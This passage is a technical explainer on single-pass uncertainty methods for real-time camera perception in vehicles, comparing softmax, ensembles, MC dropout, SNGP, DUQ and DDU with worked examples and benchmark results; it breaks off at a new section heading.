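# Single-pass uncertainty methods for real-time embedded perception

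## What must the uncertainty estimate tell a vehicle, and why is it costly to obtain?

Single-pass uncertainty methods run a neural network once on an input to produce both a prediction and an estimate of how far to trust it. The best-known ways of estimating uncertainty run several networks, or run one network many times, which can take too long for a vehicle that has only milliseconds to process each camera image.

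Camera perception takes a few standard forms. In classification the network gives a whole image one label, for instance "stop sign" for a cropped picture of a sign. In semantic segmentation it labels every pixel as road, footpath, car, sky and so on. In object detection it draws a box around each object and labels the box. The labelling step is much the same in each. For every image, pixel or box the network computes one raw score per class, known as a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

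$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and signpost into probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network chooses the label with the highest probability, and that probability serves as its confidence. "Confident" here means only that this number is high. Using these probabilities to judge how far to trust a prediction requires no extra computation, so softmax is the baseline every other method has to beat.

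A vehicle can use an uncertainty estimate to decide how to act. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car whose detection network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way. They say the car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) discuss the first fatality involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, which they attribute to the perception system confusing the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the vehicle might have made a better decision if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that reading, though this is a conjecture about one accident. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that uncertainty matters only if resolving it would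 change what the vehicle plans to do, and that most existing work does not consider whether it would.

### Noise in the image and gaps in the training data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. A car far down the road covers a handful of pixels, which may not hold enough information to tell a van from an estate car. More training images will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a network that has seen very few overturned lorries has little basis for labelling one. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as when a network trained on dry daytime streets in one city has to work on a snowy night in another. Epistemic uncertainty should rise when such a shift occurs.

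Kendall and Gal tested how epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty respond to more training data and to unfamiliar input. They trained a segmentation network on a quarter, half or all of the training images in CamVid, a set of labelled driving scenes, then ran it on other CamVid scenes and on photographs of indoor rooms. Epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.00196 to 0.00136 as the training set grew, and rose to 0.0118 on the rooms. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend with the amount of data. Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase on unfamiliar input. Their depth-estimation results support this, but in the segmentation test it rose from 0.111 to 0.264. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore sometimes changes on unfamiliar scenes, but much less than epistemic uncertainty does, and it is not a reliable way to detect them.

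The split is also less clean than the definitions suggest. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the model and its inputs. For example, when glare hides a pedestrian, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible for a network that has only the camera, but may be reducible if a radar is added.

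For engineering purposes the important difference is price. A network can learn to output aleatoric uncertainty directly. In depth estimation, for example, it predicts a distance $\hat y$ and a second number $s$, the logarithm of the expected squared error, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}s$$

where $y$ is the true distance. A large $s$ shrinks the penalty for a miss, but the second term makes every increase in $s$ cost something, so training pushes $s$ up only where misses are usually large. Nobody has to label the uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal found the added computation negligible. The expensive part is the epistemic one.

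### Why a single softmax stays confident on strange input

The softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier express aleatoric uncertainty, but they leave out uncertainty about the network's own parameters, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) notes. Training produces one set of weights, and the probabilities are computed from that set alone, even though other sets could also fit the data.

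*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the consequence with a sketch of a two-class problem. Between the training points, the data closely constrain the fitted curve. Beyond them, many different curves would have fitted the data equally well, but the network uses only one, which continues in a straight line until the softmax converts its value to a probability of 1.

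*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of its prediction when almost any input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU unit, the most common building block in vision networks, passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, and each logit is a linear function of the input within each region. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the path $\alpha x$ crosses only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there. Each logit then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. This requires only the very mild condition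 that no two classes have identical slopes in that region.

Camera pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so an image cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data, and the paper acknowledges that its theorem does not directly apply to images. Overconfidence still appears in its image experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average confidence of 91% for a classifier of handwritten digits given random noise. A softmax probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, not how far it lies from the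 training data.

### Three jobs for one number

Engineers ask an uncertainty estimate to do three different jobs, and a method may do one well and another badly.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the predictions:

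$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector labels 100 objects. It gives 60 of them an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. It gives the other 40 an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. With each group as one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$, so confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. Here the detector is overconfident in both bins, which is the dangerous direction, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts. The ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall, and a bin with few objects barely affects it even if the gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

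Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the day were badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, a small older network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but substantially overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined calibration in newer model families, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg, modern networks are now often better calibrated than the ones that first raised concern. The standard fix, temperature scaling, takes little compute. It divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax, which changes the confidence but not the predicted label. But a constant tuned on familiar data cannot adjust to unfamiliar data, and Hein and colleagues point out that it cannot remove the runaway confidence their theorem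 describes.

Error ranking is how well uncertainty places wrong predictions above right ones, regardless of its absolute values. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

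A risk–coverage curve shows the same ability, but is closer to how a vehicle would use the estimate. The system ranks its predictions from most to least certain and accepts only the top part. Coverage is the fraction accepted, and risk is the error rate among those. The risk should fall as the system accepts fewer predictions. If the curve is flat, the estimate is useless, and handing the doubtful cases to another sensor gains nothing.

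A network's confidence scores can rank its predictions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a network might make ten predictions, eight of them right with confidence 0.99 and two wrong with confidence 0.95. Every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, so the AUROC is 1 and the risk at 80% coverage is zero. Yet the average confidence is 0.982 and the accuracy is only 0.8. With ten equal-width bins, all ten predictions fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.182. A planner that accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.9 would accept both mistakes. Conversely, a network that is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.8 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

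Real networks tend to rank their errors well but report too much confidence. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an error AUROC of 93% for the plain softmax, while its wrong answers still had an average confidence of 80%. They also warn about cases where errors are rare, as they are in a good perception network. Only about 5% of the predictions in that test were wrong, and the softmax's precision, the share of flagged predictions that are errors, averaged 43% over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Improving calibration does not reliably improve ranking either. *SegWithU* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, notes that temperature scaling may improve the probabilities but does not optimise the ranking of errors across an image.

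Out-of-distribution detection means telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, whether or not the prediction is right. It is also scored by AUROC, but this score is not interchangeable with the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions. A car in thick fog may be unlike anything in the training set and still be labeled correctly, while a distant pedestrian on a clear day may be ordinary and still be mislabeled. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the image has changed but its true label is still among the network's classes, as with the foggy car, so accuracy and calibration are still meaningful. In the second, the object belongs to none of those classes, so no answer can be right and the best possible result is high uncertainty.

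### Asking several networks, or one network several times

A single network keeps only one of the many explanations that would fit the data, whereas a deep ensemble keeps several. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains $M$ networks of the same design on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and averages their probabilities. It recommends five networks. In its experiments, giving each network its own random sample of the data, as other kinds of ensemble often do, made results worse because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. Random starting weights are enough because they lead training to different solutions, which agree where the data constrained them and tend to diverge where it did not.

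Averaging alone blurs the two kinds of uncertainty together, so one has to measure the disagreement. The usual way subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

$$I = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\right]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H[p_m]$$

Entropy $H$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the difference $I$ is called the mutual information. Take two members and the classes "pedestrian" and "signpost". If both members assign 0.5 to each class, $I$ is zero, because the image is ambiguous and the members' predictions match. If one member assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 for each class, but each member makes a fairly confident prediction and $I$ is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. This disagreement is the epistemic signal, and it fails if all members make the same mistake, which nothing in the method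 prevents.

MC dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same image through the network $T$ times, switching off a different random selection each time. They use the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. They also showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs every setting of the network's parameters by how well it explains the data. The approximation is rough. The thinned-out networks are all variations on a single trained solution, so according to Gillis and Trappenberg the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

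Ensembles are well regarded largely because of a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortion increased, but those of ensembles held up best. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes, the 75th-percentile ECE across these conditions was 0.164 for the softmax baseline, 0.129 after temperature scaling, 0.109 for MC dropout and 0.053 for an ensemble of ten. Five members gave most of the benefit. Extra capacity did not seem to explain the improvement, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on CIFAR-10 under medium to heavy distortion.

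Even then, deep ensembles did not lead in every test. MC dropout had a slightly lower ECE in the mildest conditions, and another method did best on handwritten digits. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they cite later work finding that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that some of the benefit is available with less computation. Ensembles remain a reasonable benchmark, but their uncertainty estimates should not be treated as ground truth.

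### The time a frame allows

A camera running at 30 Hz delivers an image every 33.3 ms. If the perception network needs 12 ms per image, one run leaves 21.3 ms to spare. Running five ensemble members in sequence, or one network five times with MC dropout, takes 60 ms. This is longer than the interval between images, so the system must drop frames or fall steadily behind. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car travels 1.8 metres in those 60 ms. A single-pass method that adds 20% to the original network's running time takes 14.4 ms.

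These figures are illustrative, and a real vehicle has less time for perception. Tracking, route planning and often further cameras share the same processor, so perception never has the full 33.3 ms. Two runs would take 24 ms, which is within that limit but might well exceed the time actually available.

Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes of MC dropout can run in parallel, in which case the delay need not grow. That holds only if the hardware has enough capacity. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 ms per image on a large desktop graphics card of its time. They report that memory limits made the passes hard to run in parallel, so 50 samples often meant a 50-fold slow-down, which would be 7.5 seconds per image for that network. If only the last few layers contain random units, the earlier layers need to run just once and the slow-down is far smaller. MC dropout also needs less memory for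 weights than an ensemble, since it stores one set while an ensemble of five stores five.

Faster chips have not solved this problem. *Uncertainty-Guided Inference-Time Depth Adaptation for Transformer-Based Visual Tracking* (2026) still describes ensembles and MC dropout as impractical for real-time tracking, and *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) considers repeated random passes unattractive within the time limits of self-driving. Neither judgement is a measurement on a particular vehicle computer, but they suggest that designers have used much of the added speed for larger networks and more tasks, so a fivefold increase in computation is about as unwelcome as it was in 2017, when Kendall and Gal named real-time epistemic uncertainty as an open problem.

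## How can an output layer measure distance from the training data?

A classification network has two parts. The hidden layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, known as its features, and the output layer turns those features into logits. In an ordinary network the output layer is linear. For each class $k$ it multiplies the features by a set of learned weights $\beta_k$ and adds up the results:

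$$z_k = h(x)^\top \beta_k$$

The weights define a direction in feature space. The logit grows as the features move in that direction, whether or not any training image lies nearby.

A simple network might separate pedestrians from cyclists using only two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. With two classes, a single logit $g$ is enough, and the probability of "pedestrian" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. If the training pedestrians cluster around (2, 0) and the cyclists around (−2, 0), the output layer might learn $g=2h_1$. A typical pedestrian then gets a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. An object at (6, 0) lies well beyond every training pedestrian, yet its logit is 12 and its probability is above 0.9999. An object at (2, 50) is even further away, but it gets the same 0.98 as a typical pedestrian because the layer gives $h_2$ no weight. The layer's confidence therefore depends only on an object's distance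 from the boundary between the classes.

One remedy, used by Hein and colleagues, is to keep the linear layer but train the network to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that their method also looks for the worst case near each of these inputs. The alternative is to change the output layer, or add something beside it, so that the calculation uses distance directly.

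### Distance awareness and the worst case

The best-known layer of this kind belongs to SNGP, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced it, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, revised it. They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty $u(x)$ depends on distance from the training data through some steadily increasing function $v$:

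$$u(x)=v\bigl(d(x,\mathcal{X}_{\text{train}})\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training examples. This distance must reflect differences in content, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values without changing what it shows.

Taken literally, the definition can assign the same distance to a point far from the data as to a point among them. If half the training examples are at −2 on a line and half are at 2, a point at 0, where there are no data, has an average distance of 2, and so does a point in the middle of either cluster. The layer that Liu and colleagues build does better because its uncertainty depends mostly on the training examples closest to the input.

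The case for distance awareness rests on a worst-case argument, which needs a measure of success. Expected calibration error is unsuitable because a model that outputs the overall class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated. The argument instead uses strictly proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the log score, which equals $-\ln p$ when the predicted probability of the true class is $p$.

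Next they divide all possible inputs into a familiar region, which the training data cover, and everything else. The data say nothing about the true labels in the unfamiliar region, so no amount of training can minimise the expected penalty there. What a designer can do is minimise the largest penalty that any true distribution could cause. With $K$ classes, the solution is

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar})+\frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

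In words, use the trained prediction on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability on unfamiliar ones.

The proof splits the total penalty into two terms, one for each region, because the regions do not overlap. The training data determine the term for the familiar region. In the unfamiliar region, nothing links the true label at one input to the label at another, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single input. With two classes and the log score, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 receives a penalty of 2.30 if the less likely class is true, while 0.5 and 0.5 receives 0.69 either way. With $K$ classes, any unequal prediction gives some class a probability below $1/K$, which raises the worst-case penalty. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of scores that includes the log score.

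The theorem shows that a model needs $P(\text{familiar})$. It doesn't prove that judging familiarity takes a good notion of distance, though that is a reasonable inference. The worst case is also very pessimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes an adversarial world in which the true class is as different as possible from the predicted one. A pickup truck shown to a network trained on trucks is still closer to a truck than to anything else, so spreading the probability evenly over truck, pedestrian and sky would throw away useful information. Liu and colleagues also treat distance from the class boundary as a better guide than distance from the training data when test images resemble the training images and the aim is to find ambiguous ones.

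### The SNGP output layer, step by step

SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers of an ordinary network, so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. It also replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before training, the logit function could be almost any smooth function centred on zero, and the training data then narrow the possibilities. A kernel sets how closely the logits of two inputs go together. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between their features:

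$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2\right)$$

If the kernel's amplitude $\sigma^2$ is 1, the kernel $k$ equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. With one training example whose logit is known exactly, the variance of the logit at a new input is $1-k^2$, which is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. Far from all the data, the variance returns to its prior value and the mean logit returns to zero. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* that the zero mean produces equal class probabilities there, as the worst-case argument requires.

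An exact Gaussian process is impractical at this scale. It requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, $N$. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Classification is also a problem because the calculation has an exact closed form for Gaussian noise but not for class labels. SNGP therefore makes two approximations.

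The first replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. The layer passes $h(x)$ through $D$ cosines with random frequencies and offsets:

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos\bigl(W h(x)+b\bigr)$$

The entries of $W$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. If two inputs have similar features, their cosines nearly agree and the product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is close to $\sigma^2$. If their features are far apart, the cosines are unrelated and the positive and negative terms in the product cancel. On average, the product equals the RBF kernel. Liu and colleagues used $D=1024$ in their 2020 experiments.

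The logit for class $k$ is now $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$, which has the same form as the ordinary linear layer, with $\phi$ in place of $h$. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, the logit for fixed weights cannot keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. It does not settle at zero, though, and in a one-dimensional test Liu and colleagues saw periodic ripples where an exact Gaussian process is smooth.

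The second approximation concerns the weights $\beta_k$. Ordinary training finds a single best setting $\hat\beta_k$. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution there and sets its width from the curvature of the training objective, so that a sharp peak means well-determined weights. The inverse of its covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix, is a weighted sum over the training examples:

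$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{i,k}\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

The weight $w_{i,k}$ is $\hat p_{i,k}(1-\hat p_{i,k})$, where $\hat p_{i,k}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for training example $i$. Before any data, the precision matrix is the identity matrix $I$, and each example adds precision along its direction $\phi_i$.

Because this matrix is a sum over examples, the computer can build it up one batch at a time during the last pass through the training data, then invert it once when training ends. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen during that pass, since changing them changes every $\phi_i$. Liu and colleagues found that leaving them unfrozen made no significant difference, probably because the features have nearly stopped changing by then. The matrix has about a million entries when $D$ is 1024, and the 2020 version stores one matrix for each class.

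For a new input, the variance of the logit is a quadratic form in its random features:

$$\mathrm{var}_k(x)=\phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma_k\,\phi(x)$$

Suppose a model has two random features, and all 400 training examples have $\phi=(1,0)$ and a predicted probability of 0.5. Each example adds $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ to the prior precision of 1 in that direction, so the precision becomes 101 and a new input with the same features has a variance of about 0.01. An input with $\phi=(0,1)$ still has a variance of 1, because no training example covers that direction.

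As a side effect, the weighting makes the variance depend on how certain the network was about its training examples as well as how many of them lie nearby. If the network had classified those 400 examples with probability 0.99, each would have contributed only 0.0099, and the variance at the familiar input would be 0.20 instead of 0.01.

The last step combines the logit and its variance into a probability. The exact answer is the average of the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of logits. The 2020 experiments approximated it with ten random draws, which involve only the output layer and need no further runs of the network. The 2022 version uses a formula instead, the mean-field approximation:

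$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\pi}{8}$$

The constant comes from replacing the two-class probability curve with a cumulative Gaussian curve that has the same slope at zero. The average has an exact solution for the Gaussian curve. Liu and colleagues found that the formula and the random draws performed similarly.

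The typical pedestrian's logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.982 with no adjustment. If the variance is 0.1, the divisor is $\sqrt{1+0.3927\times0.1}\approx1.02$, which reduces the logit to 3.92 and leaves the probability at about 0.98. If the variance is 20, the divisor is about 2.98, the logit falls to 1.34 and the probability to about 0.79. Even a variance of 200 would leave the probability at 0.61. The adjustment lowers confidence, but it cannot bring the probability down to 0.5 unless the logit also moves towards zero.

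The variance cannot always reach 20. Far from the data it levels off at around $\sigma^2$, so with an amplitude of 1 the same logit would never give a confidence much below 0.97. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimising the log score on a small set of held-out images of the familiar kind. They point out that it rescales the logits much as temperature scaling does, and generally has little effect on out-of-distribution detection, since multiplying every variance by a constant leaves their order unchanged. The amplitude matters a great deal for calibration. A value tuned on familiar images also determines how far confidence can drop on unfamiliar ones, and the tuning doesn't check whether that is far enough.

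The effect of the new output layer alone is hard to judge because the two SNGP papers report conflicting results. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images in the 2020 experiments, adding the layer without spectral normalisation raised the expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.029, while the full method lowered it to 0.018. In the 2022 experiments, the layer alone cut the error from 0.029 to 0.017, and spectral normalisation gave no further improvement. The tuned amplitude may account for some of this. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports errors after temperature scaling of 0.0085 for a plain softmax network and 0.018 for SNGP. A plain network with temperature scaling can therefore be calibrated as well as SNGP or better on familiar images, so the argument for SNGP has to rest on its results on unfamiliar ones.

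### When random features run out

Unlike an exact Gaussian process, a model with random cosine features can become confident far from its training data. Each cosine repeats forever, so a training example in one part of feature space also adds precision for inputs far away. There are only $D$ directions, and with enough data every one of them becomes well determined. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by fitting a curve to data with a gap in the middle. With a thousand training points, SNGP was very uncertain inside the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, its uncertainty there was as small as it was on the data, even though the gap still contained no points. This matters for perception networks because vehicle fleets collect a great many images.

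Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) keeps the RBF kernel but summarizes the training set with a small number of learned artificial examples in feature space, called inducing points. The kernel between a distant input and every inducing point is close to zero, so the variance returns to its starting value however large the training set was. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary softmax network.

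Liu and colleagues, however, tested a Gaussian process with inducing points on a one-dimensional toy example. It failed to return to its prior away from the data, and its predictions depended on where the inducing points had ended up. They add that a more modern version may fix this. Each group has shown that the other's approximation can fail on a simple curve, but neither result shows which one fails more often on images.

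SNGP also merges epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in its final probabilities. A value of 0.6 may mean that the object resembles two classes at once or nothing in the training set. Fortuin and colleagues address this by adding a second source of noise to the logits. A small extra layer predicts the size of this noise from the features. The Gaussian process models uncertainty due to distance from the training data, while the added noise models uncertainty due to labels that are ambiguous or often wrong, such as those of similar dog breeds. They average the result over random draws at the output.

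### Distance to class centroids

A more direct approach gives each class a reference point and measures how far an input lies from it. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call their version Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ. For each class $c$ it stores a centroid $e_c$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and a weight matrix $W_c$ that converts the network's features into a list of the same length. For each input it computes one kernel value per class:

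$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is a length scale that sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty as one minus that value. The software library described in *probly* (2026) uses centroids of 512 numbers and a length scale of 0.1. At that scale, an average squared difference of 0.001 per number gives a kernel value of 0.95, and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.08. With 512 features, each class needs a matrix of about 262,000 weights.

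Softmax probabilities have to add up to one, so with $K$ classes, at least one class always gets a probability of $1/K$ or more. DUQ's kernel values have no such constraint, so they can all be near zero, which indicates that the input fits none of the classes.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It pulls an image towards the centroid of its own class and pushes it away from the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's images. A penalty on large weights stops the centroids from drifting ever further apart. A second penalty, on how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, helps prevent feature collapse, in which unfamiliar images end up with features like those of familiar ones. Without this second penalty, DUQ's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was 0.861, below the 0.906 of a plain softmax network. Adding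 it raised the AUROC to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of an ensemble of five networks, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

DUQ can give an ambiguous image the same score as an unfamiliar object. If the average squared difference between two centroids is 0.2 per number, an image halfway between them is at a quarter of that, 0.05, from each, so its largest kernel value is 0.08. A completely unfamiliar object at 0.05 from its nearest centroid also gets 0.08. The ambiguous image calls for another sensor or a closer look, while the unfamiliar object calls for a new kind of training data, but van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two cases. DUQ's yes-or-no training also doesn't extend to predicting quantities such as depth.

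DUQ may fail to train when there are many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its training objective did not converge with a hundred classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same failure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes it to the penalty on the output's response to the input. Replacing that penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning the settings carefully made training possible, but results still varied widely between runs. DUQ's AUROC on house numbers was 0.887 ± 0.063, compared with 0.896 ± 0.016 for DDU, a simpler method.

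DUQ can be trained with a hundred classes. Liu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 and reached 78.5% accuracy, against 79.8% for an ordinary network. Driving datasets often have around twenty classes, between the ten that DUQ handles well and the hundred where it becomes unreliable, so an engineer would have to try it to see whether it works.

### A density fitted to the features

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, leaves the softmax layer in place and measures familiarity separately. The network trains in the usual way, with spectral normalisation in its hidden layers. One further pass through the training set then collects the features $z=h(x)$ of every image and computes, for each class, their mean $\mu_c$, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share of the data $q(c)$. These describe a Gaussian cloud around each class. For a new input, DDU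 adds up the density of all the clouds at that point:

$$q(z)=\sum_{c}q(c)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

Low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. A clear view of an ordinary car should give high density and low entropy, while a distant shape that could be a van or an estate car should also give high density, but with high entropy. If the density is low, neither the predicted label nor the entropy is very reliable.

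Mukhoti and colleagues use a result about ensembles to argue against using softmax entropy for both kinds of uncertainty. If an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy on two inputs but its members disagree more on one of them, the members' average entropy must be lower on that input. At least one member is therefore more confident on the input that causes more disagreement. A designer who trains only one network cannot know whether it is that member.

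DDU keeps the softmax layer even though the Gaussian clouds could also supply class probabilities, because the clouds that best describe where the features lie are generally not the ones that best separate the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues show an artificial example in which a clearly ambiguous point comes out as certain when the clouds supply the class probabilities.

One test of the split used active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled images whose labels would help it most. The pool held 60 ambiguous handwritten digits for every clear one. Choosing by softmax entropy tends to pick ambiguous digits, which teach the network little, and accuracy peaked at about 50%. Choosing by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images.

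In out-of-distribution detection, DDU separated familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.977, the plain softmax 0.944, SNGP 0.940 and DUQ 0.937. The differences shrink when the unfamiliar images look more like the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 photographs in place of house numbers, the ensemble scored 0.921, DDU 0.913 and SNGP 0.911. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers to recognise as unfamiliar, DDU scored only 0.594 with a standard network, and the softmax scored 0.507, barely above chance.

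DDU is simple to add, but a single Gaussian per class is a crude description of the features. If cars by day and cars by night form two separate groups of features, one Gaussian has to cover both and will assign high density to the empty space between them. Rare classes are also a problem because, with 640 features, a class needs at least 641 examples before its covariance matrix can be inverted without some extra correction. Storing that matrix takes about 410,000 numbers per class.

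The density also has no natural scale, so someone has to choose a threshold. It does not lower the softmax confidence by itself, so a planner that reads only the class probability does not benefit from it. The softmax is still needed to catch mistakes on familiar kinds of image, which density is not meant to detect.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DUE and DDU as equal to deep ensembles for out-of-distribution detection and SNGP as slightly worse, though they base these ratings on studies that used different networks and datasets. They also note that all four methods measure distance within one trained network's features, so they cannot represent the possibility that another network, equally good on the training data, would have learned different features and given a different answer.

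### One density for every pixel

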